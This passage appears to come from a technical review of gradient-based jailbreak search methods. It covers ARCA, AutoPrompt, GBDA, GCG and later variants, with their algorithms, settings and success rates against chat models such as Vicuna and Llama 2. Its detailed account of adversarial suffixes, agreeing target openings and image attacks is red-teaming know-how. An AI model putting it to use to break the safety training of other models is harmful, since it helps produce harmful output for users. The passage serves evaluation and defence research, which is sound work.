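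They built ARCA for auditing, which means looking for unwanted behaviour before a developer releases a model. An auditor may know what kind of behaviour to look for but not the exact words, for instance a French prompt that the model continues in English. ARCA therefore searches for a prompt x and an output o together. The auditor supplies a function φ(x, o) that scores how well a pair fits the description, and the search maximises

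φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x)

The second term favours outputs that the model would produce, and λ sets its weight. A pair counts only if the model writes o when it always picks the most probable next token. This is guaranteed if p(o | x) is above 0.5, because every token in o then has a probability above 0.5 and is therefore the most probable choice. The model often wrote o even when p(o | x) was much lower.

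### How ARCA updates a token

ARCA starts from random tokens and goes through the positions in order. At each position it draws 32 random tokens from the vocabulary, tries each of them in the text, and computes the gradient there. It then ranks every token v by the dot product of its embedding with the average gradient:

score(v) = e_v · (1/32) Σⱼ gⱼ

where gⱼ is the gradient with the jth random token in place. ARCA tests the 32 highest-ranked tokens exactly, keeps the best one, and moves to the next position. It stops when it finds a suitable pair, or after 50 passes through the text.

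AutoPrompt computes the gradient only at the current token. In the earlier toy example with tokens A to D, the gradient at A ranked the worst token, D, first. The gradients at A, B, C and D are (−1, −0.2), (0, −0.2), (−1, 0.8) and (2, 1.8), and their average is (0, 0.55). The toy example has a loss to minimise, so lower scores are better:

| Token | True loss | Score from the gradient at A | Score from the average gradient |
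|---|---|---|---|
| A (current) | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| C | 2.3 | −0.2 | 0.55 |
| D | 5.1 | −3.4 | 1.1 |

Averaging moves D from first place to last. The loss in this example is quadratic, so the average gradient equals the gradient at the tokens' average embedding, (1, 0.75), and the tangent plane is effectively taken there instead of at A. This loses some local detail, so A and B now tie although B is better, but the exact tests can separate them.

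The average also depends on which tokens ARCA draws. If it drew only A and B, D would still come first. Jones and colleagues used 32 gradients because no more would reliably fit in memory. They conjecture that averaging makes the estimate less noisy and fits the loss better across the whole vocabulary.

### Keeping exact terms exact

Searching for the output as well as the prompt creates another problem. Suppose the current output is "blue whale" and ARCA is choosing a replacement for "whale". The embedding of "whale" affects only the predictions for later tokens, and the output has none. The gradient of log p(o | x) with respect to that embedding is therefore zero, so a gradient ranking doesn't distinguish likely last words from unlikely ones.

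One run of the model on the prompt followed by "blue" gives the exact probability of every possible next token. ARCA adds the logarithm of each token's probability to that token's score. To replace "blue", it uses the exact probability of each candidate at that position and uses gradients only to estimate how the candidate would affect the probability of "whale". For tokens in the prompt, it has only the gradient estimate.

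Jones and colleagues measured the benefit of averaging by fixing the output in advance, which makes the exact term irrelevant. They searched for prompts that made the 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2 produce specific toxic phrases from online comments. On three-token phrases, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time, AutoPrompt 29%, and GBDA (the search over probability distributions described earlier) 4%. These rates exclude phrases for which no run of any method found a prompt. With those phrases included, all three methods failed more than half the time.

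The gap was smaller when the targets were the names of the 100 US senators: ARCA's success rate was 72% and AutoPrompt's was 58%. One of ARCA's prompts, "football Cincinnati coach", led GPT-2 to name Tommy Tuberville, who coached football at Cincinnati before entering the Senate. When the prompts could contain only lowercase tokens, the rates fell to 55% for ARCA and 30% for AutoPrompt.

The exact term mattered when the output could change. ARCA found some French and German prompts with English continuations, while AutoPrompt found none.

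### The test on chat models

In these experiments the attacker wrote every token before the output. Carlini and colleagues instead tested ARCA and GBDA in the chat setting described earlier, where a fixed marker follows the user's message. They took harmless conversations from Open Assistant, a public collection of dialogues, and cut each one off after a random number of rounds. The attacker could add 30 tokens before or after the user's question. The goal was to make the model produce a toxic phrase of one to three tokens, taken from the set Jones and colleagues used. An attack succeeded if the phrase appeared anywhere in the answer.

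They attacked three public models: GPT-2, which has no chat or safety training; a version of LLaMA trained to chat but not to refuse; and Vicuna, a version of LLaMA with further training meant to prevent harmful answers.

| Model | ARCA, tokens before the question | ARCA, tokens after the question | GBDA, tokens before the question | GBDA, tokens after the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
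| LLaMA | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

When the tokens came after the question, ARCA succeeded about eight times as often on LLaMA as on Vicuna, which suggests that alignment training helped. When they came before the question, ARCA succeeded on only 2% of cases with LLaMA. LLaMA had no safety training, so that low rate must have another cause, most likely the difficulty of controlling an answer with tokens farther away from it.

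Carlini and colleagues say low rates were to be expected, since ARCA had succeeded less than 40% of the time at making GPT-2 write toxic phrases, even with full control of the prompt. Their own success rate on GPT-2 was much higher, at 84%. This may be because they used a longer attack than Jones and colleagues, whose prompts had only two to eight tokens. Carlini and colleagues also used a more lenient test of success, since the phrase no longer had to come first.

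It's unclear which aligned model they attacked. The paper's main text cites the original Vicuna, but its appendix links to StableVicuna, a version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The 8% may not be directly comparable with later results on Vicuna.

### Robust models or weak attacks

To test whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were too weak, Carlini and colleagues ran the attacks on problems they knew to be solvable. The idea comes from *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), a study of defences for image classifiers. An attack that can't find a solution known to exist will probably make a defence look stronger than it is. According to that study, such a check could have exposed weak evaluations of 11 of 13 peer-reviewed defences that other attacks later broke.

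Carlini and colleagues designed their test cases following Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023). That paper, *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, recommends deterministic defences partly because they are easier to evaluate. Carlini and colleagues made their models deterministic too, by always choosing the most probable next token.

Choosing a rare output first and then looking for a string that produces it could take forever, so they worked backwards:

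1. Take a short passage from Wikipedia, which will stay fixed.
2. Put many different token strings in front of it, either all strings of a given length or a random sample of a million.
3. Run GPT-2 on each combination and record what it writes next.
4. Keep passages that almost always lead to the same output but occasionally lead to another, and make the least likely output the target.

In the paper's example, the passage is the single word "Barack", which GPT-2 nearly always continues with "Obama". If "The first name [" comes before it, the model is likely to write a closing bracket instead. An attack passes if it finds any string that leads to the bracket, even if brute force found a different one. The targets don't have to be harmful, because the test evaluates the attack's search, not the model's training.

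Carlini and colleagues set the difficulty so that about one string in a million works. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 2.5 billion two-token strings, and roughly 2,500 of them would be solutions. The attacker had to find a solution using 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens. The researchers then made the task easier by allowing more tokens than the original solution needed.

| Tokens allowed, relative to the known solution | ARCA | GBDA |
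|---|---|---|
| The same number | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 times as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| 5 times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| 10 times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

ARCA missed nearly 90% of the solvable cases, and more than two thirds even with ten times as many tokens. GBDA did much worse. Brute-force search had already found a working string for each case, so these misses are failures of the two search methods.

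### What a failed attack is worth

A failed search is informative only if the search would probably have found a solution if one existed. Given 1,000 models that some adversarial string can break and 1,000 that none can, a search that finds 11.1% of existing solutions would fail on 889 models in the first group and all 1,000 in the second. If we know only that the search failed on a model, the chance that a working string exists is 889 out of 1,889, or 47%, down from 50% before the search. With GBDA, which finds 3.1% of existing solutions, the chance would be 49% after a failure. With a search that found 90%, it would be 9%.

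On GPT-2, ARCA's success rate was 84% with toxic phrases and 11.1% on the brute-force cases, so the rate depends heavily on the target and on how rare the solutions are. The 11.1% therefore isn't an estimate of how often ARCA would find existing solutions on Vicuna. Carlini and colleagues built the cases only for GPT-2, because brute force on larger models would have taken too much computation. They reason that attacks which fail on GPT-2, an easier model to attack, are unlikely to work on harder ones. This is plausible, and it means that the low rates on Vicuna can't establish whether Vicuna is robust.

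Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness on a different task in *GPT, But Backwards*. They fed random strings of one to ten tokens into a small language model and tried to recover each string from the scores the model gave to every possible next token. A solution existed every time, but ARCA recovered only 10.1% of the strings, compared with 11.8% for greedy coordinate gradient and 14.1% for PEZ. The researchers' own method, which searches over weighted mixtures of tokens, recovered 79.5%, so a better search could find most of the strings that the others missed.

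Skapars and colleagues call a failed search "ambiguous" because the string may not exist, it may have a different length, or the search may have missed it. They also show how to learn more from a failure by first measuring how often the search succeeds on known cases. On the same small model, their method finds about 90% of random four-token strings within 1,000 steps, so if it finds nothing in that time, a four-token solution is fairly unlikely. For longer strings, the same failure would be much weaker evidence because the search finds fewer of them.

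### The same goal with images

Carlini and colleagues also attacked models that accept images. These models turn an image into vectors and pass them to a language model alongside the text embeddings, so the attacker can adjust the pixels by ordinary gradient descent.

The attack started from random pixels and adjusted them for up to 500 steps to make the answer more likely to start with the target phrase. The questions again came from Open Assistant and the phrases from Jones and colleagues. The attack succeeded in every case on all four models tested: LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of Mini GPT-4.

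The changes to the starting image were small. The average distance between the original and final pixels was 0.86 for LLaVA and between 2.51 and 3.91 for the other models. The paper describes LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable, but the other models' averages are only three to five times as large. The attacker did not need to keep the changes small, so the distances only indicate how easy each attack was.

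Mini GPT-4 is the most useful comparison because its developers attached an image encoder to Vicuna without changing Vicuna's weights. Safety training had not removed the model's ability to produce the toxic phrases, and the right input vectors made it produce them every time. However, comparing the image and text attacks does not cleanly test continuous against discrete search, because an image gives the attacker many pixels to adjust, while the text attacks had 30 tokens, and the vectors that come from an image need not match those of any text.

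### The conjecture

From these results, Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack might be able to make aligned language models produce harmful output. Their reasons were that the image attacks had found input vectors that led to such output, and that the existing text attacks had missed solutions known to exist. Neither reason proves that any text would make an aligned model produce harmful output, since the vectors came from images and the known solutions were harmless strings for GPT-2. Carlini and colleagues asked that future attacks at least pass their brute-force tests before anyone uses those attacks to judge a defence.

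The experiments also covered a narrow range of models and harms. All the models were public and small by 2023 standards, and the image features of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were not yet available for testing. Carlini and colleagues chose toxic phrases as targets because a program can easily check for them, but making a model swear is a much smaller feat than extracting accurate, dangerous instructions. In one image attack, a model that had refused to help with a serious crime then gave advice, but it was poor, probably because the model wasn't capable of better.

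Broader definitions of harm are harder to test. *Position* (2025), subtitled "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress", argues that attacks and defences are both difficult to evaluate because a general-purpose model has no single well-defined task to secure. Each brute-force case has an exact target and a known solution, which avoids this difficulty but also means that these cases measure only the strength of the search.

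The attacks were also white-box, and Carlini and colleagues expected little immediate harm from them. The open aligned models of the time were built from open base models without safety training, which anyone who wanted harmful text could use directly. The results mattered more as a warning to developers who might take the failure of existing attacks as proof of safety. Zou and colleagues confirmed the conjecture the same year with greedy coordinate gradient, which Ben-Tov and Sharif call a "landmark demonstration" of how brittle alignment training was.

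## Greedy coordinate gradient compared with AutoPrompt

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) differs from AutoPrompt in one step. AutoPrompt picks a position and then looks for the best replacement there, whereas GCG considers replacements at all positions in the same round. Zou and colleagues call this a "seemingly minor change", but they found that it had a surprisingly large effect. The search may not be the only reason they succeeded, because they also aimed for a different kind of output than Carlini and colleagues did, whose attacks on chat models had mostly failed.

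### Swaps at every position

The attacker leaves the user's request as it is and appends an adversarial suffix, a run of tokens found by the search. In outline, the search works like this:

```
suffix ← filler tokens
repeat for T rounds:
    compute the gradient at every suffix position
    for each position i:
        C[i] ← the k tokens that the gradient ranks highest
    repeat B times:
        i ← a random position
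        w ← a random token from C[i]
        compute the exact loss with w at position i
    make the swap that gave the lowest loss
```

Zou and colleagues used 20 positions, k = 256, B = 512 and 500 rounds. The shortlists then contain 20 × 256 = 5,120 possible swaps. Each round tests 512 of them, about 26 per position, and makes one. All 500 rounds take 256,000 tests, fewer than the 640,000 needed to test every single-token swap once with a vocabulary of 32,000. *HarmBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks on language models, puts the time to find one suffix for a model with 7 billion parameters at 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics card.

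GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist tokens at each position, then uses exact losses to choose between positions. Because it never compares gradient scores between positions, it avoids the problem described earlier, where a low score at one position may predict less improvement than a higher score at another. Drawing at random from the shortlist also makes sense if, as Cardoso and colleagues found, the gradient is barely useful for ranking the top candidates against each other.

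Searching all positions might help when only a few still need better tokens. Suppose 16 of the 20 positions already hold good tokens, and 5% of the shortlisted swaps at the remaining four would lower the loss. Helpful swaps then make up 1% of the whole shortlist. GCG's 512 tests include about five of them on average and miss them all less than 1% of the time, so it improves the suffix in nearly every round. A search that picks one position at random finds about 13 helpful swaps when it picks one of those four positions, but that happens in only one round out of five on average. In the other rounds it finds none, and if it always makes the best swap it tested, it makes the suffix worse.

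GCG's loss can also rise, because the published algorithm makes the best swap in the batch without checking that it beats the current text. When choosing suffixes to try on other models, Zou and colleagues kept the one with the lowest loss from the run.

### An opening that agrees

The attacker wants the model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Zou and colleagues considered using a complete harmful answer as the target but saw two drawbacks. A request has many acceptable answers, and some may be much more probable than the one the attacker wrote. A complete answer also fits only one request, and they wanted a suffix that would work for many.

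They instead used an opening in which the model agrees to the request and restates it, such as "Sure, here are the names of three rivers" for a harmless request to name three rivers. The loss covers only this opening. They expected that a model that began this way would go on to answer, as Carlini and colleagues had observed with harmful openings.

Restating the request in the target keeps the answer on the subject. If the target were only a word of agreement, the search could succeed with a suffix that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke, because the model would still begin by agreeing. Asking the model in plain words to begin by agreeing was already a known trick, but Zou and colleagues say that it worked only marginally and that slightly better alignment training could often stop it.

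Although the search started from arbitrary filler, some of the suffixes it found contained a partly readable instruction asking the model to begin its reply in roughly the way the loss rewarded. Others contained no such instruction. Zou and colleagues had the impression that readable fragments were more common when they optimised a suffix for several requests and models at once.

### One suffix for many requests

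To find a suffix that works for many requests, GCG adds up their losses, each computed with its own target opening. It limits each request's gradient to a length of 1 so that no single request dominates, ranks tokens by the sum of these gradients, and chooses the swap with the lowest total loss. AutoPrompt already averaged gradients over many inputs, so combining them is not new to GCG.

The search begins with one request and adds the next only when the suffix works on all the current ones. Zou and colleagues found that this worked better than starting with every request at once. It also saves computation, because testing a swap takes one run of the model per request. With all 25 of their requests, testing 512 swaps in a round takes 12,800 runs.

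The sum can also include losses from several models. If the models share a vocabulary, each entry of the one-hot gradient refers to the same token in every model, so the attacker can add the gradients directly. Attacks that optimise embeddings can't combine gradients this way, because each model has its own embeddings.

### The matched comparison

Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt, PEZ and GBDA on two open chat models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. All four methods optimized 20 tokens for 500 steps. AutoPrompt used the same k and B as GCG, while PEZ and GBDA each ran from 16 random starting points and kept the best result.

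"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" used two tasks from AdvBench, its collection of harmful strings and requests. In the first, the model had to reproduce an exact string, 16 tokens long on average, and the searched tokens made up the whole user message. In the second, the model had to make a reasonable attempt at complying with a request, and a person sometimes had to judge whether it had. The paper ran a separate search for each of 100 strings and 100 requests. It also optimised a single suffix on 25 requests and tested it on 100 others.

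| Model and method | Exact strings | Single requests | One suffix, 25 training requests | One suffix, 100 held-out requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, GCG | 88% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Vicuna, AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Vicuna, PEZ | 0% | 11% | 4% | 3% |
| Vicuna, GBDA | 0% | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| Llama 2, GCG | 57% | 56% | 88% | 84% |
| Llama 2, AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% | 36% | 35% |
| Llama 2, PEZ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
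| Llama 2, GBDA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GCG's lead is largest on exact strings, which are the most demanding test of the search because the model has to choose every token correctly. If it got each of 16 tokens right 99% of the time, independently, it would reproduce the string 85% of the time. At 92% per token, that falls to 26%. Modest differences in how well two searches control the model can therefore produce a gap like the one on Vicuna. Testing for a compliant answer hides such differences because the answer doesn't have to match an exact string.

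AutoPrompt performs nearly as well as GCG on single requests. The four-point gap on Vicuna is negligible, and the 11-point gap on Llama 2 is only about one and a half standard errors if the two sets of results are independent. Zou and colleagues write that GCG succeeded on "a vast majority" of requests to Llama 2, which overstates its 56% success rate.

The other large gap was in the shared-suffix test on Llama 2, where greedy coordinate gradient succeeded on 84% of held-out requests and AutoPrompt on 35%. But each figure comes from a single suffix, and a second run might have found a better or worse one. Many of the 100 held-out requests also probably resemble the 25 used in the search, since *HarmBench* counts only 58 distinct behaviours in AdvBench after removing duplicates and rewordings.

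Surprisingly, a single suffix shared across requests did better on Llama 2 than suffixes made for each request. The shared suffix got 84 of 100 held-out requests answered, so most such requests have a 20-token suffix that works, and many of the failed individual searches missed one. Zou and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the shared search used more computation, and having to satisfy 25 requests may have steered it away from suffixes that produce the right opening without a real answer.

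*HarmBench*, which used a more varied set of requests, did not find the same pattern. GCG succeeded on 34.5% of the standard requests to the same Llama 2 model when it optimised a separate suffix for each request, and on 20.0% when it optimised one suffix for several requests together. The 84% may be largely due to a lucky suffix or to similarity among the requests.

PEZ and GBDA were also at a disadvantage in computation. Each ran 500 steps from each of 16 starting points, for a total of 8,000 gradient steps. If each step takes one forward and one backward pass, and the two passes take equal computation, GCG used about 16 times as much. The success rates of zero for PEZ and GBDA on exact strings show that these settings don't work, but not how the methods would compare with GCG given equal computation.

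### How AutoPrompt's batch was filled

Zou and colleagues say that GCG and AutoPrompt used the same number of model runs per round. But with one position and k = 256, AutoPrompt has at most 256 different swaps to test, so a batch of 512 must include repeats, which add no information because they give the same loss.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* doesn't say how AutoPrompt's batch was drawn. If it was 512 random draws from AutoPrompt's shortlist, matching how GCG samples from its own, it would contain about 221 distinct tokens. If each shortlisted token was tested once, it would contain 256. GCG's 512 random draws from 5,120 possible swaps would include about 487 distinct ones. Either way, AutoPrompt tested roughly half as many distinct swaps per round as GCG, which may account for some of GCG's advantage. Giving AutoPrompt a shortlist of 512 tokens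 would have made the comparison more even.

*HarmBench* compared the methods again on other requests and many more models. A separate classifier judged whether each answer attempted the task. The table gives success rates on HarmBench's standard requests, which need no accompanying text or image. The last column gives the rates for requests sent without any attack.

| Model | GCG | AutoPrompt | PEZ | GBDA | Request alone |
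|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 34.5% | 17.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 36.0% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 90.0% | 75.5% | 18.2% | 16.3% | 21.5% |
| Vicuna 13B | 87.0% | 47.0% | 9.8% | 7.4% | 13.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 88.0% | 79.0% | 57.0% | 61.7% | 46.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 90.5% | 79.5% | 79.6% | 80.0% | 83.0% |

GCG beat AutoPrompt on every model except one trained specifically to resist GCG, on which both scored zero. GCG's advantage is therefore not limited to AdvBench, and in this comparison it also appears on Vicuna.

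On both Vicuna models, PEZ and GBDA did worse than the request alone (last column), so their suffixes evidently did not help. Zou and colleagues published no such baseline for their white-box tests, and some of the 11% that PEZ scored on Vicuna may have been requests the model would have answered anyway. Zephyr's developers had not trained it to refuse, so an attack can add little to the request alone.

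*Claudini* has the test that comes closest to isolating the search. It ran existing methods as baselines for its AI agents' designs and gave each the same total computation, so a method that tests fewer swaps per round gets more rounds. Each target was a random string of ten tokens, and the prompt was 15 tokens long, with no request and no agreeing opening. The prompt had room for an instruction to repeat the target, so a solution should have existed in each case. The figures are average losses on targets the agents had not seen, and lower is better.

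| Model | GCG | AutoPrompt | ARCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.62 | 11.67 | 12.26 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.15 | 7.55 | 9.51 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.55 | 6.66 | 8.72 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.04 | 13.87 | 3.75 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.78 | 6.47 | 1.28 |

GCG beat AutoPrompt on all five models, so AutoPrompt's smaller number of different tests per round probably does not explain the whole gap. It could still have wasted some computation if this version of AutoPrompt drew its batches with repeats.

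ARCA's results complicate the explanation, because it also changes one position at a time but had a lower average loss than GCG on both Gemma models. Its results on Gemma-7B varied so much between targets that the difference there means little. Still, searching all positions is evidently not always necessary, and averaging gradients over several tokens may sometimes make up for not doing so. Zou and colleagues thought that combining ARCA's averaging with a search over all positions would probably improve on GCG, but left this for later work.

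### How much came from the target

AutoPrompt succeeded on 95% of single requests to Vicuna, while ARCA, a similar method, succeeded on only 8% of cases against an aligned model in Carlini and colleagues' tests. This gap is hard to explain by the search method alone. The most obvious difference is the target output. Carlini and colleagues wanted the model to answer a harmless question with a toxic phrase, while Zou and colleagues wanted it to agree to the request it was given.

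The two experiments also differ in the model, the number of tokens, the search and the test of success, so we can't tell from them how much the target contributed. We can't tell from the comparison within Zou and colleagues' paper either, because they gave all four methods the same target, which is the right way to compare searches.

*PAL* (2024) introduced GCG++, a version of GCG with changes to the loss and the target. With GCG's default settings and 500 steps, GCG++ raised the success rate from 56% to 80% on Llama 2, from 86% to 96% on Vicuna, and from 70% to 80% on OpenChat-3.5. With 1,000 steps, it reached 94% on Llama 2, while GCG stayed at 56%.

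*A Survey on Large Language Models with Multilingualism* (2024) describes the two changes in GCG++. The attack replaces the usual loss with one whose gradient is less likely to vanish, and it adapts the target to the model's usual answer format. Llama 2 assigns a high probability to a space token at the start of its answer. A target without that space starts with an improbable token, so the search has to make that token more likely as well as overcome the refusal.

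*PAL* also tested a version of GCG++ without gradients. With GCG's default settings and the ordinary loss, it succeeded on 78% of the requests to Llama 2 after 1,000 steps, compared with 56% for GCG and 94% for the full GCG++. On this model, the other changes in GCG++ evidently helped more than removing the gradient hurt. The paper concludes that gradients are "only moderately useful" for attacks of this kind. Testing swaps exactly can find good ones without a gradient ranking if the target is easy enough to reach. Similarly, random candidates had done almost as well as ranked ones on positive film reviews.

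That conclusion depends on the task. Many different suffixes may get a model to comply with a request, but far fewer will make it produce an exact string. *PAL*'s result for compliance therefore doesn't show that random candidates would do equally well when the target is an exact string.

The target that made these attacks possible was far from the best one. Xu and colleagues got their largest improvement by changing the target and the loss, and *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* likewise found that a single fixed form of agreement greatly limits GCG.

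Zou and colleagues give another reason why nobody had built such an attack earlier from parts that already existed. Most earlier text attacks targeted classifiers, so researchers focused on preserving the meaning of the text, as in HotFlip's word swaps. But an aligned chat model should refuse a harmful request whatever follows it, so the attacker can append any tokens.

### Newer and larger models

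Vicuna and Llama 2 date from 2023, and the models in the tables above have between 2 and 70 billion parameters. In *HarmBench*, size made little difference within a model family. GCG succeeded on 34.5% of standard requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 36.0% to the 70-billion-parameter version. Success rates varied much more between families, which *HarmBench* attributes to differences in training data and methods.

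*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) tested GCG on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, which has about 20 billion parameters. It found the model harder to attack than smaller ones but still vulnerable. Attacks succeeded more often on coding prompts than on those from the usual safety benchmarks. The paper calls the model's size unprecedented for gradient-based attacks, although *HarmBench* had already used GCG on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

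The same paper compared two ways of counting successes, matching set phrases at the start of the answer and having GPT-4o judge what the answer means. Phrase matching consistently gave higher success rates. It is especially likely to favour attacks that optimise the opening of an answer, because it checks only the opening.

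## Later search methods compared at equal compute

Since 2023, researchers have changed almost every part of GCG, including how it ranks tokens, how it tests swaps and where it starts. Most measured the gain against their own runs of GCG, with different models and budgets, so the published figures don't show which changes help most. *Claudini* later ran 33 published methods under the same conditions.

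### Changes to the gradient

GCG computes a new gradient in each round and discards the old one. Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, rank tokens by a running average instead:

g ← μg + (1 − μ)gₜ

Here gₜ is the latest gradient and μ sets the weight of the older ones. Suppose μ is 0.6, a token's running score is −2 and its latest score is +1. The new score is 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × 1 = −0.8, so the token may stay on the shortlist even though its latest score is unfavorable. Zhang and Wei call this method MAC.

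Momentum matters most when one suffix has to work for many requests. MAC takes the requests one at a time and chooses each swap by its loss on the current one, so a swap that helps with one request can undo progress on another. The running average carries some information from earlier requests into the ranking of swaps. With μ at 0.6, shared suffixes had an average success rate of 48.6% on Vicuna, compared with 38.1% for GCG. Results varied so much between the five runs that this gain is only about 1.4 standard errors. With a separate suffix for each request, momentum raised the rate only from 75.0% to 76.0%.

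Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, change how the gradient travels back through the model. A language model is a stack of blocks. Each block takes an input z, computes something from it, R(z), and passes on the sum z + R(z). The gradient therefore returns by two routes, one directly through z and one through R. If g is the gradient at the block's output, the gradient at its input is

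g + γ R′(z)ᵀg

with γ = 1. Li and colleagues set γ to 0.5, which halves the contribution of the second route. They took the idea from attacks on image classifiers. Afterwards they analysed the two routes and found that the contributions point in partly opposite directions in most blocks, and that the direct route has a much larger effect on the loss.

With this change, Llama 2 chat produced the exact target opening for 72% of requests, up from 54%. Adding a second change, which uses the model's activity at a middle layer, raised the rate to 87%. Halving the gradient through the direct route instead of the other one reduced the rate to zero. A deliberately altered gradient can thus rank swaps better than the true gradient, which is accurate only for tiny changes.

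*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (May 2026) goes further and doesn't compute the gradient at all. A linear formula predicts it from the model's activity at an intermediate layer, so the forward pass can stop there and no backward pass is necessary. The attacker first has to fit the formula to texts from earlier GCG runs, and may have to refit it for a new model or a new kind of target. On requests from HarmBench, the predicted gradient did about as well as the real one:

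| Model | GCG | GCG with predicted gradient | Random suffix, no search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.4% | 50.9% | 5.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 17.2% | 19.4% | 8.1% |

Where the attacks succeeded at all, the new version produced 2 to 2.4 times as many successes per second. Removing the backward pass could not produce that speed-up with GCG's usual settings, because when a round tests 512 swaps, the backward pass accounts for less than 1% of the computation. These attacks took roughly 3 to 10 seconds per request, compared with 20 minutes for a full GCG search, so they must have been much shorter searches in which the gradient took a larger share of the time.

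### Changes to the swaps

GCG tests hundreds of token swaps in each round but makes only one. In *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Jia, Pang and colleagues take the seven tested swaps with the lowest loss and combine them cumulatively. They build one text with the best swap, another with the best two, and so on up to all seven. They then compute the exact loss of each text and keep the one with the lowest.

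Suppose the loss is 2.0 and the three best swaps would individually lower it to 1.6, 1.7 and 1.8. The first two together might lower it to 1.3, while adding the third might raise it to 1.5 because it interferes with the others. The search would then make only the first two swaps. The exact tests detect this interference, which the gradient estimates can't show.

*Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) objects that these extra tests take time, but seven more tests add only about 1% to the 512 already run each round. Its alternative, MAGIC, uses the gradient to select j positions and changes about √j of them at once, for example four out of 16. This avoids testing each swap individually first, but it may combine a good swap with three bad ones.

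Another way to save time is to reduce the compute each test takes. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) scores all the candidates with a small draft model and runs a few of them, the probe set, on the target model to see how well the two models' scores agree. If they agree closely, the search can use the draft scores to discard most of the candidates and test only the rest on the target.

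If the target model has 7 billion parameters and the draft model has 0.5 billion, scoring 512 candidates with the draft model takes about as much compute as 37 runs of the target. With 32 candidates in the probe set and 32 remaining after filtering, the whole round takes the equivalent of about 100 target runs instead of 512. This reduction in compute is worthwhile only if the draft model rarely discards the best swaps.

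### Where the search starts and where the tokens go

Jia and colleagues also changed the starting point. They ran one search on a request that was easy to attack and used the resulting suffix, instead of filler, to start the searches for all the other requests. Their third change was a different target text. They tested each change separately on Llama 2 chat with 50 requests:

| Version | Success rate | Average rounds |
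|---|---|---|
| GCG | 54% | 510 |
| Several swaps per round | 72% | 418 |
| Start from an earlier suffix | 68% | 64 |
| Different target | 82% | 955 |
| All three | 100% | 55 |

The new target produced the largest gain in success but made the search slower. Starting from an earlier suffix saved the most rounds. In the same paper's tests, MAC and probe sampling each succeeded on 56% of requests against Llama 2 chat, one more request out of 50 than GCG.

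Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, kept the search method unchanged but moved the tokens in front of the request. They attacked five chat models with 100 requests each and had GPT-4 judge the answers.

| Model | Tokens before the request | Tokens after the request |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 10% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 45% |
| Mistral 7B | 71% | 94% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35% | 40% |
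| Vicuna 7B | 83% | 91% |

Putting the tokens first helped only on Qwen. Eddoubi and colleagues also tried each string in both positions and counted a success if either worked, which raised the rate on Vicuna from 83% to 99% for strings optimised to come first. This helps an attacker who can try twice, but the higher rate comes from two attempts rather than one. A different second attempt, such as a suffix from a new search, might have helped as much.

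### One task and one budget

*Claudini* compares all the methods on the task where GCG beat AutoPrompt, which is to make a model produce ten random tokens from a 15-token prompt. The researchers removed most of the parts that other methods use specifically against safety training, such as penalties for refusals, so the task tests only the search.

Each search gets 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. By the paper's formula, a forward pass takes two operations per parameter for each token, and a backward pass takes four. For a 7-billion-parameter model processing 25 tokens of text, 10¹⁷ operations are enough for about 286,000 forward passes, or about 550 rounds of GCG that each test 512 candidates.

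The researchers also tuned 25 of the methods with Optuna, a program that searches for good settings automatically, running 100 trials per method on Qwen-2.5-7B. They then tested the 12 best configurations on new targets. The table gives the average loss over five models for some of the methods, where lower is better.

| Method | Main change from GCG | Default settings | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | none | 4.43 | 3.26 |
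| Li and colleagues, first change only | weaker gradient through R | 3.23 | 2.97 |
| Li and colleagues, both changes | also uses a middle layer | 3.43 | 2.51 |
| TAO-Attack | ranks by direction, then distance | 3.26 | 3.46 |
| MAC | momentum | 3.85 | 2.74 |
| Jia and colleagues | several swaps per round | 3.88 | 3.20 |
| Probe sampling | draft model | 4.10 | not tuned |
| ADC | weighted mixtures of tokens | 4.47 | 6.03 |
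| MAGIC | several untested swaps at once | 5.18 | 4.56 |
| GCG++ | different loss and target | 6.83 | not reported |

(Jia and colleagues call their own method I-GCG. *Claudini* uses that name for Li and colleagues' method instead and lists Jia and colleagues' method as MC-GCG.)

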